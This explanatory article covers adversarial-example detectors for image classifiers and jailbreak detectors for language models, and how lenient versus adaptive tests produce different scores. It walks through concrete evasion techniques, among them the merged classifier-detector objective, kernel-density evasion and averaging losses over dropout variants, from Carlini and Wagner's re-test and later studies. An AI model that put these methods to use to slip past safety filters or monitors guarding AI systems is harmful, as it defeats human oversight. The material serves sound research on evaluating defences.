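# Why detectors of adversarial inputs score well in lenient tests and fall to chance in rigorous ones

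## What a detector does, how it is scored and what can vary in a test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An adversarial detector is a program that tries to tell such inputs from ordinary ones, so that the system can refuse them. Researchers have built detectors for image classifiers for about a decade, and more recently for large language models. The papers introducing them often report near-perfect scores. Other researchers then attack the same detectors knowing how they work, and the scores fall, sometimes to the level of guessing. Both sets of scores can be accurate because they come from different tests, and what a score means depends on the details of the test.

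### Fooling a classifier and its detector

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the picture differently. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the new label as "gibbon". The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

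The pattern came from a recipe called the fast gradient sign method. Let J(x, y) be the classifier's error on image x with correct label y. The gradient of J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the error. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Changes this small are enough because they add up. If a unit in the network multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, n is about 150,000. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows. Here it limits the change to any single pixel (L∞). Other tests limit the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0).

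Carlini and Wagner (2017) observed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence could make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, and by then research had turned to detecting them instead. The resulting system combines a classifier, which assigns a label, with a detector, which computes a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. For a recent detector, described in *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, on ordinary images only, to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate signals from its later ones. Adversarial images often cause large reconstruction errors at one or a few layers, and the size and concentration of those errors feed into the score. A second component measures how unstable the classifier's output is under mild transformations of the image.

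Against such a pair an attacker needs two things at once: a wrong label and no flag. A mislabelled image that the detector flags is a failed attack, and so is an image that slips past the detector with its correct label intact. Yun and colleagues wrote both aims into a single objective, which the attacker minimises within the budget:

−(classification error) + λ · (suspicion score)

λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector relative to fooling the classifier. These two aims can conflict. On 1,000 adversarial images, the change that most increased the classification error and the change that most reduced the reconstruction score pointed in broadly opposite directions 99.8% of the time. A detector can therefore make an attack harder without preventing it.

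### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner, adapting an older scheme, tested detectors against three attackers, and the literature has largely kept their division.

A "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know that a detector exists. To simulate this attacker, the tester runs a strong attack on the classifier alone and counts how many of the resulting adversarial inputs the detector flags.

The white-box ("perfect-knowledge") attacker can read the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an input that fools both at once. Simulating this attacker takes work because the tester has to write an objective suited to the particular detector. Carlini and Wagner found that a poorly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong.

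The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained parameters or the exact training data. To simulate this attacker, the tester trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute with full access, then tries the resulting inputs on the real system. This transfer attack can work because an input that fools one model often fools another.

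An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to both fool the model and avoid being flagged. A lenient test uses attacks that were fixed in advance and designed without regard to the detector. A rigorous test approximates the worst an attacker could do within stated limits, including adaptive attacks.

Papers use different labels for what an attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. In a paper that advertises "white-box attacks", the attacker may know only the classifier, so the test can still be lenient. Yun and colleagues use "Limited Knowledge" for an attacker who has full access to the classifier but does not know there is a detector, whom Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge attacker.

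### Scores, thresholds and the meaning of chance

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary one (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018, *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*).

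Suppose that ordinary inputs get suspicion scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of about 1.64 then flags 5% of them. Suppose also that adversarial inputs have the same spread around a different mean, μ. The gap between a random adversarial score and a random ordinary one is itself normal, with mean μ and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Gneiting and Vogel state the formula for adversarial means at or above the ordinary mean. The derivation in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) needs no such condition, so the formula also covers the bottom row here:

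| Mean of adversarial scores | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The top row resembles the results of a good detector in a lenient test. In the middle row, the two kinds of input have identical scores, so the detector does no better than a program that flags 5% of inputs at random. Performance at chance means an AUROC of 0.5, or a detection rate no higher than the false positive rate.

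A detector can do worse than chance, because an attacker who can push the score down has no reason to stop at the ordinary average. In the bottom row, adversarial inputs score as more normal than normal ones, and the random program would catch twelve times as many of them as the detector does. This happens in practice. In their 2017 re-test, Carlini and Wagner found that one detector scored 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals they came from. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that recognise AI-generated images, white-box attacks alter both real and generated images, and an AUROC near 0 there means a fully reversed ranking. The defender could flag low scores instead, which would give an AUROC of 0.76 in the bottom row, but only until the attacker found out. Yun and colleagues flag both extremes by squaring the two normalised components of their score, so that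 an unusually low value also counts as suspicious.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of jailbreaks that end in a specially constructed string of text. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught 11% of them. With the bell curves of the worked example, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 72%. The attack scores were bunched just under the threshold, so raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11% to 100%. But for a service with a million ordinary inputs a day, each extra percentage point of false positives means 10,000 more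 false alarms a day. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting the detection rate at 1% false positives, but few of the papers they examined had followed even their more basic advice.

### What a tester can change

The attacker's knowledge usually matters most. Yun and colleagues made a fairly clean comparison by running two attacks on the same detector and classifier, with the same images (from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes), the same budget of 8/255 per pixel and the same threshold, set for 5% false positives. They counted the system as surviving on an image if the classifier had labelled it correctly before the attack and, afterwards, either the label was still correct or the detector flagged the image. The first attack, SimBA, made 1,000 queries to the classifier and ignored the detector. Under this attack, the classifier alone was right on 5.5% of the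 images, but the system with the detector survived on 97.6%. The second attack minimised the joint objective given above, and survival dropped to between 21% and 23%, depending on λ.

That is still better than flagging 5% of images at random would do against an attack that always changes the label. But the attack had to evade the detector as well as change the label, and on some of the surviving images it may have failed to change the label at all. Yun and colleagues also leave stronger detector-aware attacks to future work, so the true figure could be lower.

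The strength of the attack changed in that comparison too, since SimBA works without gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many defences stop the fast gradient sign method almost perfectly, but its inventors never meant it as a serious test. An adaptive attack can also be weak. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, which is called gradient masking, and the search then stalls even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of search steps does not raise the success rate and that a larger budget never lowers it. Running several attacks helps only if they really differ, and a tester who does so can score each input by the attack that did the most damage.

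A detector can score better on one dataset than on another. Carlini and Wagner found that methods that seemed to work fairly well on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, could be useless on CIFAR-10.

Changing the perturbation budget can reverse the ranking of two systems. With a budget of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, Yun and colleagues' system withstood an adaptive attack called Orthogonal-PGD on 75% of images, while a rival called BEYOND withstood it on 88%. At 8/255, roughly three times the budget, Yun and colleagues' system withstood it on 34% and BEYOND on 14%.

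The choice of threshold can change the result just as much. At that larger budget, survival for Yun and colleagues' system rises from 34% to 81% if the operator accepts a false positive rate of 50%, which means rejecting half of all legitimate images.

A tester also chooses whether to count every altered input or only those that fooled the classifier. If failed attacks are counted, a clumsy attack can make the detector look good, so *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting attack success alongside detection. The choice of ordinary inputs matters just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 curated prompts and then applied them to prompts from real users. The detector from the earlier example flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the language model it was guarding. With Meta's Llama-2 as the guarded model, resetting the threshold on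 real-user prompts lowered its average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families from 97% to 57%, even though no attacker had adapted to the detector.

### What a lenient test is good for

A lenient test measures how well a detector performs on the attacks in the test set, against people who do not know about the detector. This is useful to an operator whose users mostly paste in published jailbreaks, and Tehabsim and colleagues say openly that they measure coverage of known attacks before anyone adapts. Their study also shows that a bad result can be informative. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the same attack as one who does not, so a detector that fails the lenient test also fails the rigorous one.

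A good result against an attacker who is unaware of the detector is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page he later replaced with the joint 2019 paper, compares it to changing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places so that it shifts them by 14. The old decoding attack fails, but the cipher is no safer. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying the unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner had used that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even there, and later regretted not saying so explicitly. The argument against studying it rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows its design. A defender may keep a secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The existence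 of a detector hardly qualifies, since every refusal hints that something is checking the inputs.

This seems right as a rule for security claims, but it goes too far as a ban on lenient tests, because the operator with the recycled jailbreaks still needs a score. The operator cannot use that score to predict how the filter will perform once attackers notice it, or how it will handle next year's attacks, even from people who have never heard of it. The lenient test also doesn't reliably pick the better of two detectors. On Square, a standard attack that ignores the detector, BEYOND had an AUROC of 0.99 and Yun and colleagues' detector had 0.96, but their order was reversed under Orthogonal-PGD at the larger budget.

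## Ten image detectors re-tested in 2017

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. The detectors had scored well in their original tests, which mostly used weaker attacks. Carlini and Wagner used one strong attack throughout, first ignoring each detector and then adapting the attack to it. All ten detectors failed against a white-box attacker, though some were much harder to defeat than others.

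Three of the ten detectors used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis, which breaks images into component patterns. Two compared the statistics of suspicious images with those of ordinary ones, and two disturbed the image or the classifier to see whether the label changed. The code for seven of the ten was not public, so Carlini and Wagner had to write their own versions, which could have introduced errors. But where they re-ran the weak attacks from the original papers, their versions generally gave the same high scores. They worked with MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which their unprotected classifiers were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate.

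### One attack, adapted to each detector

The attack starts from an image x and a wrong label t, and searches for the nearest image x′, by L2 distance, that the classifier labels t. The search uses gradient descent, which improves the image in many small steps, to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the label t:

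ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is positive while another class is ahead of t, and negative once t leads. The constant κ is the lead the attacker wants. With κ = 0, a bare lead is enough. A larger κ requires more distortion, but the resulting "high-confidence" images are more likely to fool a second model.

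The weight c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack finds c by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This works with raw scores but would not with probabilities, because they can vary by several orders of magnitude and no single weight would suit the whole search.

The attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so a success rate of 100% means little without the distance between the altered image and the original. On MNIST the average distance for an unprotected classifier was 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 19 of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 a distance of 0.169 was enough, which is equivalent to less than one step per colour value. A detector is useful against this attack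 if it forces the attack to make larger changes, ideally large enough for a person to notice.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. Let D(x) be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged function G keeps the classifier's scores for its N ordinary classes and adds one more class, meaning "adversarial":

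G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, where n = N

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 12. The extra class scores 18 and wins if D(x) is 0.5, but scores 6 and loses if D(x) is −0.5. An image that G puts in a wrong ordinary class therefore fools the classifier and gets past the detector, so the attacker can run the original attack on G unchanged. Many other formulas would give the same labels, but Carlini and Wagner chose this one because it is mostly linear, so the search can still find a workable c.

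### Networks trained to recognise attacks

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added a class for adversarial images to the classifier itself. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it, added the adversarial images to the training data under the new label and trained again. On MNIST, the new classifier flagged more than 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method and 84% of those made with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a limited number of influential pixels.

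This test was demanding in one respect, because Grosse and colleagues computed the attacks on the protected classifier with full access to its parameters, but both attacks were weak. The training was also narrow, since a version trained only on fast-gradient images flagged just 10% of JSMA images and was fooled by the other 90%.

Carlini and Wagner trained the extra class on images from their own attack. When they then attacked the old, unprotected classifier, the new one flagged 98.5% of the resulting images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked. When they ran the same attack directly on the new classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attack run directly on the new classifier avoids whatever features the extra class learned from attacks on the old one.

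Zhitao Gong and colleagues built a similar detector, but they left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attack on the merged function G evaded it every time, at an average distance of 2.31. Neither group had claimed success on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, catching 70% of adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of ordinary ones, even when the attacks weren't adapted to the detectors.

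In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues accepted that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, and added that these attacks need more computation. They do, but this offers limited protection because an attacker who needs only one working image can wait for a slow search.

The third detection network, from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), takes its input from an intermediate layer of the classifier instead of from the pixels. Metzen and colleagues measured its accuracy on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 90% of the time against any attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

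In the re-test, the detector caught 99% of weak attacks. Against the stronger attack, still made without regard to the detector, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. On an equal mix of attacked and ordinary images, it would be right about 77% of the time. It may have done worse partly because a strong attack is designed to find the smallest change that works. Metzen and colleagues had found that a detector trained on large perturbations does badly on small ones, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same weakness in a similar detector.

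The white-box attack, again using G, fooled the classifier and the detector together. The average distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still only about one brightness step per colour value. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker with limited knowledge. They split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and attacked one detector using images built against the other. Keeping the detector's parameters secret would have achieved little, because 84% of these images transferred on MNIST. High-confidence images raised the rate to 98%, with 28% more distortion.

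To their credit, Metzen and colleagues had already published an adaptive attack on their own detector. Each step changed the image partly to mislead the classifier and partly to make the detector less likely to flag it. With the right balance between these two aims, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier was right on fewer than 30% of images. They then trained another detector against this attack, generating new examples throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. But that figure was measured on the kind of attack used in training, with each pixel changed by at most one brightness step.

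### Blank borders and other statistical differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the training images each accounts for. The detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the last patterns, which account for almost none of that variation. It divides each of their weights by its usual spread, then measures how widely the results vary. On MNIST, this gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0 against both the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack. Every fast-gradient image lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary images.

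Carlini and Wagner traced this large number to the border of the picture. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so many pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. PCA therefore puts these pixels into the last patterns. The last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack leaves faint traces in the border, and dividing those traces by a nearly zero spread produces an enormous score.

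The detector was in effect checking whether the border was blank, because it measured patterns from the 700th onwards, which were mostly border. A scanned digit with a speck of dust near the edge would presumably have looked just as suspicious as an adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary images and those made by their attack. In a talk on the work, they used this case to distinguish artefacts of one attack from properties that all adversarial examples share.

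The original CIFAR-10 scores were high, with an AUROC of 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.93 for the iterative attack. The size of the changes to the images probably explains much of the disagreement with the re-test. The fast gradient sign method changed every colour value by ten brightness steps, while the attack in the re-test needed a change of less than one step on average.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to beat their own detector. They added a penalty to the attack that was meant to keep the suspicion score within one standard deviation of normal. With this penalty they could not produce a single adversarial MNIST digit, and they failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector simply by letting the attack change only the early patterns. Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack may have failed because one ordinary step in a border pixel overshoots the permitted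 range by a huge factor, so the search could not make progress.

Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had turned the same idea into a defence by training classifiers on only the first few patterns. If adversarial images depend on the late patterns, removing these should make an attack much harder. The re-test of 26 such classifiers at first seemed to support this. The hardest to fool kept 25 patterns, and fooling it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the version that kept all 784.

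The comparison was misleading, though, because all 26 were fully connected networks, a design that ignores which pixels are neighbours. Almost any standard convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool, even with no defence. Carlini and Wagner tested a convolutional network with and without the reduction and found no difference.

Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the signals inside the classifier. Their detector runs a series of simple tests, one for each of several layers, and accepts an image only if it passes every test. Against an early attack, the first test alone had caught 80% of adversarial images without flagging any ordinary ones. Against the stronger attack, it caught 62% on MNIST while flagging 37% of ordinary images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40%. Each further test adds false positives, and the whole series rejected 92% of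 ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

Grosse and colleagues used another statistical method, maximum mean discrepancy, to test whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. The test computes the discrepancy between the batches, shuffles the images between them many times, and checks whether the original discrepancy is unusually large compared with those from the shuffled batches. They reported that 50 adversarial images were often enough for a clear result. They also argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training data, because a classifier is usually right on data like its training data and wrong on adversarial images. A suitable test will therefore find the difference given enough images.

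Carlini and Wagner confirmed the result for 50 images made with either of the two weak attacks. When they used their own attack, the test found no significant difference in batches of 100 images on MNIST, or even with all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10. The theoretical argument may still be right, since it sets no limit on how many images the test might need, but most attackers would submit far fewer than 10,000.

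### Kernel density and the direction of the score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two signals and combined them in one detector. The first, kernel density, measures how close an image is to the training images that share its assigned label. The comparison uses the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie together. If φ(x) is the list of signals in that layer, the density is the average, over training images s with that label, of

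exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

Each nearby training image contributes almost 1 and each distant one almost 0, and σ sets how close an image must be to count as near. A picture of a truck altered so that the classifier labels it a cat should lie far from the real cats and so have a low density.

On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.86 over five kinds of attack. The density signal looked especially effective against Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which limits the number of altered pixels, because 92% of the adversarial images had a lower density than their originals. But when the re-test used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the detector gave 80% of the adversarial images a higher density than their originals. A detector that flags low density cannot work against that attack, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

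Although the two attacks belong to the same family, the signal pointed in opposite directions. The most likely explanation is again how much the attacks changed the images. In the original test, the altered images were an average Euclidean distance of 2.70 from their originals, about sixteen times the 0.169 that the L2 attack needed on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. The ratio is only a rough guide because the classifiers were different, but it suggests that the original test measured how unusual heavily altered images look.

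Kernel density worked much better on MNIST, where it detected the strong attack as long as the attacker was unaware of the detector. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss, which is positive whenever the density of x′ is below the median for training images and zero otherwise. An image that brings this loss to zero looks more typical than half of the training set. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually flagged, and then started a second search from that image with the new loss included. Using two stages allowed each to have its own weight c.

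The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits. None of the other nine detectors forced such visible changes on MNIST. Keeping the detector's details secret did not help, because an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, could estimate the density well enough to succeed with the same distortion.

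### The detector that survived the first adaptive attack

The second signal from Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If the defender leaves dropout on after training, the classifier is slightly different each time it runs. An ordinary image should get the same label every time, while an adversarial image should get a mixture of labels because it exploits the details of one particular network.

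The detector runs the image through the randomised classifier many times, 30 in the re-test, and adds up the variance of each class probability:

U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖²

Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If all runs give the same probabilities, U is 0. If 29 runs assign probability 1 to one label and one run assigns probability 1 to another, U is about 0.064. The threshold on MNIST was 0.02, so one such run out of 30 is enough to flag an image. An attacker therefore has to fool the network in the same way on practically every run to escape detection.

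At that threshold, the detector caught 96% of images from the two weak attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which did not take the detector into account, it caught 75% of images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, the highest CIFAR-10 rate of any detector against that attack.

They then adapted the attack in the way that had worked before, replacing the detector's score in the merged function G with U(x) minus the threshold. This time the detector still flagged 60% of the resulting images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector kept most of its performance against a white-box attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

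The problem was the attack's objective, which penalized every increase in U. A plausible explanation is that U is close to zero both for the original image, which all variants label correctly, and for an image that all variants label t, but high for the images in between, on which the variants disagree. A search that starts at the original therefore tends to get stuck before it reaches an image that all variants label t.

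The attack that worked leaves U out altogether. It replaces the loss for one classifier with the expected loss over the random variants:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · E[ℓᵣ(x′)]

In practice, the attacker samples several variants and averages their losses, so the search pushes all of them towards the same wrong label. Once they all output that label, U is low, and the attacker does not need to reduce it separately. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

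The two attempts used the same detector, threshold and attacker access, and differed only in the loss. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because its objective is poor, not because the detector is strong, as happened when Hendrycks and Gimpel attacked their own PCA detector. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because anyone can check that the image has the wrong label and no flag. Over the following years, researchers developed gradient methods that made failed attacks easier to diagnose, but a failure could still be due to a poor objective.

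The original results already showed that dropout uncertainty could miss an attack. One of the attacks that Feinman and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 kept altering each image long after it had been misclassified, and only 4% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than their originals. The combined detector still scored well on them, with an AUROC of 0.95, because the density signal fell in 99% of cases. The two signals were meant to compensate for each other in this way. Carlini and Wagner attacked them separately, so their results do not directly measure the combination.

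The last of the ten detectors also disturbs the input, but without randomness. Li and Li blurred each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. This undid 80% of low-confidence attacks by someone unaware of the blur. But averaging over a square is the same operation a convolutional network performs in each layer, so an attacker can treat the blur as one more layer at the front. When Carlini and Wagner did so, they had to change the images no more than they did to fool the unprotected classifier.

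### Combining weak detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel had expected that attackers might get around any single detector. They proposed using several together, since an image that evades one might have to become more conspicuous to another. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10 by combining Gong's network, Metzen's network and kernel density. An image was rejected if any of the three flagged it.

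They adapted the attack with one small change, setting D(x) in the merged function to the highest of the three detectors' scores so that it is negative only when all three accept the image. The distance needed rose about 60%, from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, but the changes to the image remained invisible.

He et al. suspected that images built to evade one detector tend to evade the others too. Their figures support this only in part. Images built against Metzen's network also evaded kernel density 92% of the time and Gong's network 51% of the time, but images built against kernel density evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. The detectors were therefore not duplicates of one another. However, an attacker who optimises against all three at once doesn't need evasion to transfer between them, and images that evade all three turned out to exist close to the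 originals.

The results were much the same for feature squeezing, a detector designed from the start as a combination. It compares the classifier's output on the input image with its output on a smoothed copy and on a copy with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack produced images with an average suspicion score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for unmodified images.

### What the detectors did achieve

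By Carlini and Wagner's count, six of the ten detectors were already much less effective than reported against an attacker unaware of them. Against the white-box attacker, five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. The distances give a more detailed picture:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance without it | Distance with it | Increase |
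|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | – | – | nearly fivefold |

The dropout figure is hard to reconcile with the summary count, because CIFAR-10 is the harder of the two datasets and no other detector came close to a fivefold increase on it. Carlini and Wagner call dropout by far the most effective of the ten. They explain that the attacker must fool many different networks with one image, which is known to be harder than fooling a single network. They consider randomness the most promising direction for further work.

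Whether a fivefold increase counts as protection depends on the budget. If a tester had allowed only twice the unprotected distance, many of the attacks on the dropout detector would probably have failed, and it would have kept much of its score. But the unprotected distance on CIFAR-10 is only 0.169. Five times that is about 0.85, or about four brightness steps per colour value, and the altered images still looked like the originals. A budget of 8/255 per pixel, which later tests often use, allows a distance of up to 1.7. Kernel density raised the distance by a smaller factor on MNIST, but the unprotected distance there was much larger, so the attack came closer to being visible.

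Carlini and Wagner concluded from the re-test that there were so far no known intrinsic properties that separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. Every property in the seven papers had turned out to depend on the attack or the dataset. The re-test does not prove that detection is impossible. A general limit came only later, with a theorem that links detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly.

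### How the authors wanted detectors tested

Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report false positives, use the strongest known iterative attacks, and test on more datasets than MNIST. With some detectors that had been tested only on MNIST, no accurate classifier could be trained on CIFAR-10. Others failed to detect even CIFAR-10 images altered with the fast gradient sign method.

They also asked researchers to show that white-box attacks fail. The test is to write one function that is low when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimise it with a strong attack. This is the most important recommendation and the hardest to satisfy. The first attack on dropout followed this method and still led to the wrong conclusion. People who design a detector are also poorly placed to judge whether they have attacked it hard enough, because every failed attack makes their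 work look better.

Publishing a detector's code lets other people look for attacks that its designers missed. Carlini and Wagner released their own code on a page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*. Seven of the detectors they tested had no public code. They asked the designers for it but still had to rebuild all seven before testing them.

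## Five image detectors tested against several attacks at once

The largest falls in the 2017 re-test came after Carlini and Wagner had adapted their attack to each detector. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) did not adapt their attacks to the detectors. Their attacker can read the classifier's parameters but does not know that a detector exists. They attacked each image in several ways, discarded the versions that failed to fool the classifier, and credited the detector only if it flagged all the others. Under this rule, two of the five detectors fell from an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10. Some of the losses come from attacks unlike those the detectors were built for, and some come from the scoring rule, which would also lower the score of a detector that merely guesses.

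### Four ways to mislead a classifier

Most of the attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back within the budget whenever it strays outside. Granese, Picot and colleagues varied what the search tries to increase. Let p be the classifier's probabilities for the original image, q those for the altered image, and y the correct label. The four objectives, with Gini impurity in its standard form, are:

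- cross-entropy: −log q(y)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p · log(p/q)
- Fisher–Rao distance: 2 · arccos(Σ √(p·q))
- Gini impurity: 1 − Σ q²

Cross-entropy is the usual classification error. The KL divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the output has moved from where it started. Gini impurity ignores both the correct label and the original output, and measures only how undecided the classifier is. The difference is easy to see with two classes and an image that the classifier at first labels correctly with probability 0.9:

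| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Fisher–Rao | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original) | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.76 | 1.85 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.82 | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The first three objectives keep rising as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label grows, so they push the image deep into the wrong class. Gini impurity peaks at the boundary between the classes, where the two labels are equally likely. A Gini attack changes the label only by stepping slightly over that boundary, and its next step leads back towards it. The classifier therefore gives the two labels nearly equal probability on the resulting adversarial images, while it mislabels images from the usual attacks with high confidence.

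This shrinks the difference that feature squeezing measures between the classifier's outputs for an image and for its simplified copies. Suppose squeezing restores the probability of the correct label to 0.9. If the attack had lowered that probability to 0.01, the two outputs differ by 1.78, summed over both classes. If a Gini attack had lowered it only to 0.49, they differ by 0.82.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. As the L1 budget, which limits the total change to an image, increased from 5 to 40, feature squeezing's AUROC against the cross-entropy attack rose from 0.77 to 0.99. A larger budget let that attack push images deeper into the wrong class, where they were easier to detect. Against the Gini attack, the AUROC started at 0.68, never rose above 0.77 and ended at 0.71.

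### The detectors and the attacks

Three of the five detectors learn from examples of adversarial images. KD-BU, from Feinman and colleagues, combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an image from the distances to its nearest neighbours. NSS (natural scene statistics) checks whether the pixels follow the statistical regularities of ordinary pictures, without using the classifier.

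Granese, Picot and colleagues trained these three detectors on a single attack. For NSS on CIFAR-10, that attack was PGD under the L∞ distance with a budget of 0.03125, or about 8/255 per pixel. The other two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, need no adversarial images for training. MagNet learns to reconstruct ordinary images and flags images it reconstructs poorly.

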